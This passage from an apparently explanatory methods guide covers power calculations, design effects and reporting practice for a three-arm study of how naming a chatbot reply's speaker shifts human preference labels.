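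n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of judgments in each arm, p is the average of the two rates (0.525), and d is the difference between them (0.05). The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. Using their unrounded values gives about 1,570 judgments per arm.

This assumes that the judgments are independent, as they would be if each came from a different person. When one person judges 20 pairs, the answers tend to resemble each other, because someone who enjoys anecdotes will often choose them. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between raters. It ranges from 0, when two answers from the same rater are no more alike than answers from different raters, to 1, when each rater always gives the same answer.

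To correct for this, the team multiplies the sample by the design effect, which *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives as 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments in each cluster (here, one rater) and ρ is the correlation between them. With 20 judgments per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the team needs about 3,060 judgments per arm, or 153 raters. Three arms need 459 raters and 9,180 judgments. At 50 cents per judgment, the price Ghafouri and colleagues use in an example, that would cost about $4,600.

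| Judgments per rater | Design effect | Judgments per arm | Raters per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1,570 | 1,570 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 2,280 | 228 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 3,060 | 153 |
| 50 | 3.45 | 5,420 | 109 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 9,340 | 94 |

Giving each rater more work soon stops helping. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that the information from repeated ratings has a ceiling of 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the ratings. With a correlation of 0.05, one rater's judgments are worth at most 20 independent ones, so each arm needs at least 79 raters however long they work. The ceiling is far lower for repeated ratings from a language model. On one benchmark, ten ratings of the same item were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A team testing a model as the judge should therefore spend its budget on more pairs rather than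 on repeat ratings of the same pair.

Simulations in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) likewise show that statistical power drops sharply when only a few people supply the same total number of judgments. Small studies have been common in this field. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined the most common design for human ratings at a 2019 language-technology conference, in which three workers judged each of 100 items. For typical data, that design could reliably detect only differences of about a fifth of the rating scale or more.

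The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and it could be much too low if raters imagine different speakers. In the earlier example, where 70% of raters imagined a human, the correlation on pairs like the hiking one would be about 0.36 if each rater stuck with one speaker throughout. The correlation should be lower in an arm where everyone accepts the same named speaker, so a much higher correlation in the unnamed arm would be another clue that raters were imagining different speakers.

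The required sample also depends on the size of the shift. Detecting a change from 50% to 70%, which is plausible for invented relatives, takes only about 185 judgments per arm with the same clustering. The 3,060 figure applies separately to each kind of pair for which the team wants to detect a 5-point shift. Twenty judgments split among sympathy, opinions and controls won't give a precise estimate for any of them. The team should choose its main comparison in advance, most naturally the AI arm against the unnamed arm. If it tests all three comparisons and divides the 5% significance level equally among them, it needs about 4,070 judgments per arm.

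It also needs many different pairs. The effect of an author's name varied greatly between Lorge's quotations, and the effect of a speaker may vary as much between replies. If everyone judges the same 20 pairs, the result may apply only to those 20. Drawing each rater's pairs from a pool of several hundred would support a more general conclusion, if the analysis accounts for differences between pairs as well as between raters.

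Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simpler rule for testing whether raters prefer one chatbot to another at all. For 90% power, the number of judgments needed is about 2.63 divided by the square of the margin over 50%, or roughly 1,050 for a 5-point margin. The two-arm test here would need about 2,100 independent judgments per arm for the same power, because both arms have sampling error.

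Lee also recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments to estimate the margin. A pilot of that size is useful for finding confusing wording, but it can't measure a small shift. In Lee's example, 56% of 50 judgments favour one chatbot, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%.

Lee warns that an inconclusive comparison often means the study was too small, not that the options are equal. Even with 3,060 judgments in each arm, identical results would be consistent with a true difference of about 3.5 points in either direction. The same applies to the controls, so the team should report that range rather than claim that the speaker made no difference.

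### What to record with the dataset

To close the gaps in disclosure that D'Alonzo and colleagues criticise, a dataset should come with:

- the full instructions, including worked examples, the text on the rating screen and later clarifications, with dates;
- the speaker named, and what raters learned about who wrote the replies and how their choices would be used;
- whether raters were extending the designers' views, supplying evidence or making a decision;
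- a code for each rater and for the version of the instructions behind each label;
- the results for every arm and the controls, the correlation within raters, and the answers about whom they pictured.

The last two items need the most care because codes and written answers could identify people. But without a code for each rater, nobody else can calculate the design effect. If a team doesn't store the instruction version with each label, a later team can't separate the arms or give a reward model the missing context.

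### What to do if the arms differ

The team should look at the controls first. If the controls shift too, the team should rewrite the questions and rerun the test before drawing any conclusion about the speaker. If they don't, the team can use the pattern across the three arms to help decide what to do next.

| Pattern on the other pairs | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed arm matches the human arm, and the AI arm differs | Most raters pictured a person | Name the AI and collect new labels for these pairs |
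| Unnamed arm matches the AI arm, and the human arm differs | Most raters already pictured an AI | Keep the labels and name the AI in future |
| Unnamed arm falls between the other two | Raters pictured different speakers, or switched between them | Name the AI and collect new labels |
| Unnamed arm falls outside the other two | Raters pictured another speaker, or the questions differ in some other way | Read the interviews and revise the questions |
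| All three arms match closely | The speaker matters little here, or raters ignored the instruction | Check whom raters say they pictured |

These next steps assume that the team wants to know what people prefer from an AI. Averaging the three arms would be a mistake, because raters in each arm answered a different question. The team needs new labels only for the kinds of pair where preferences shifted, so it could keep its existing labels for code. If raters ignored the instruction, practice with feedback may work better than adding another sentence to it, as it did when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to judge routes in a driving game.

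Raters in the AI arm may still disagree about whether a chatbot should say "I'm so sorry". Under the extension model, the designers should decide, add an example to the instructions and test the revised instructions on new pairs. If the team wanted evidence about people's preferences, it should preserve the disagreement and report it.
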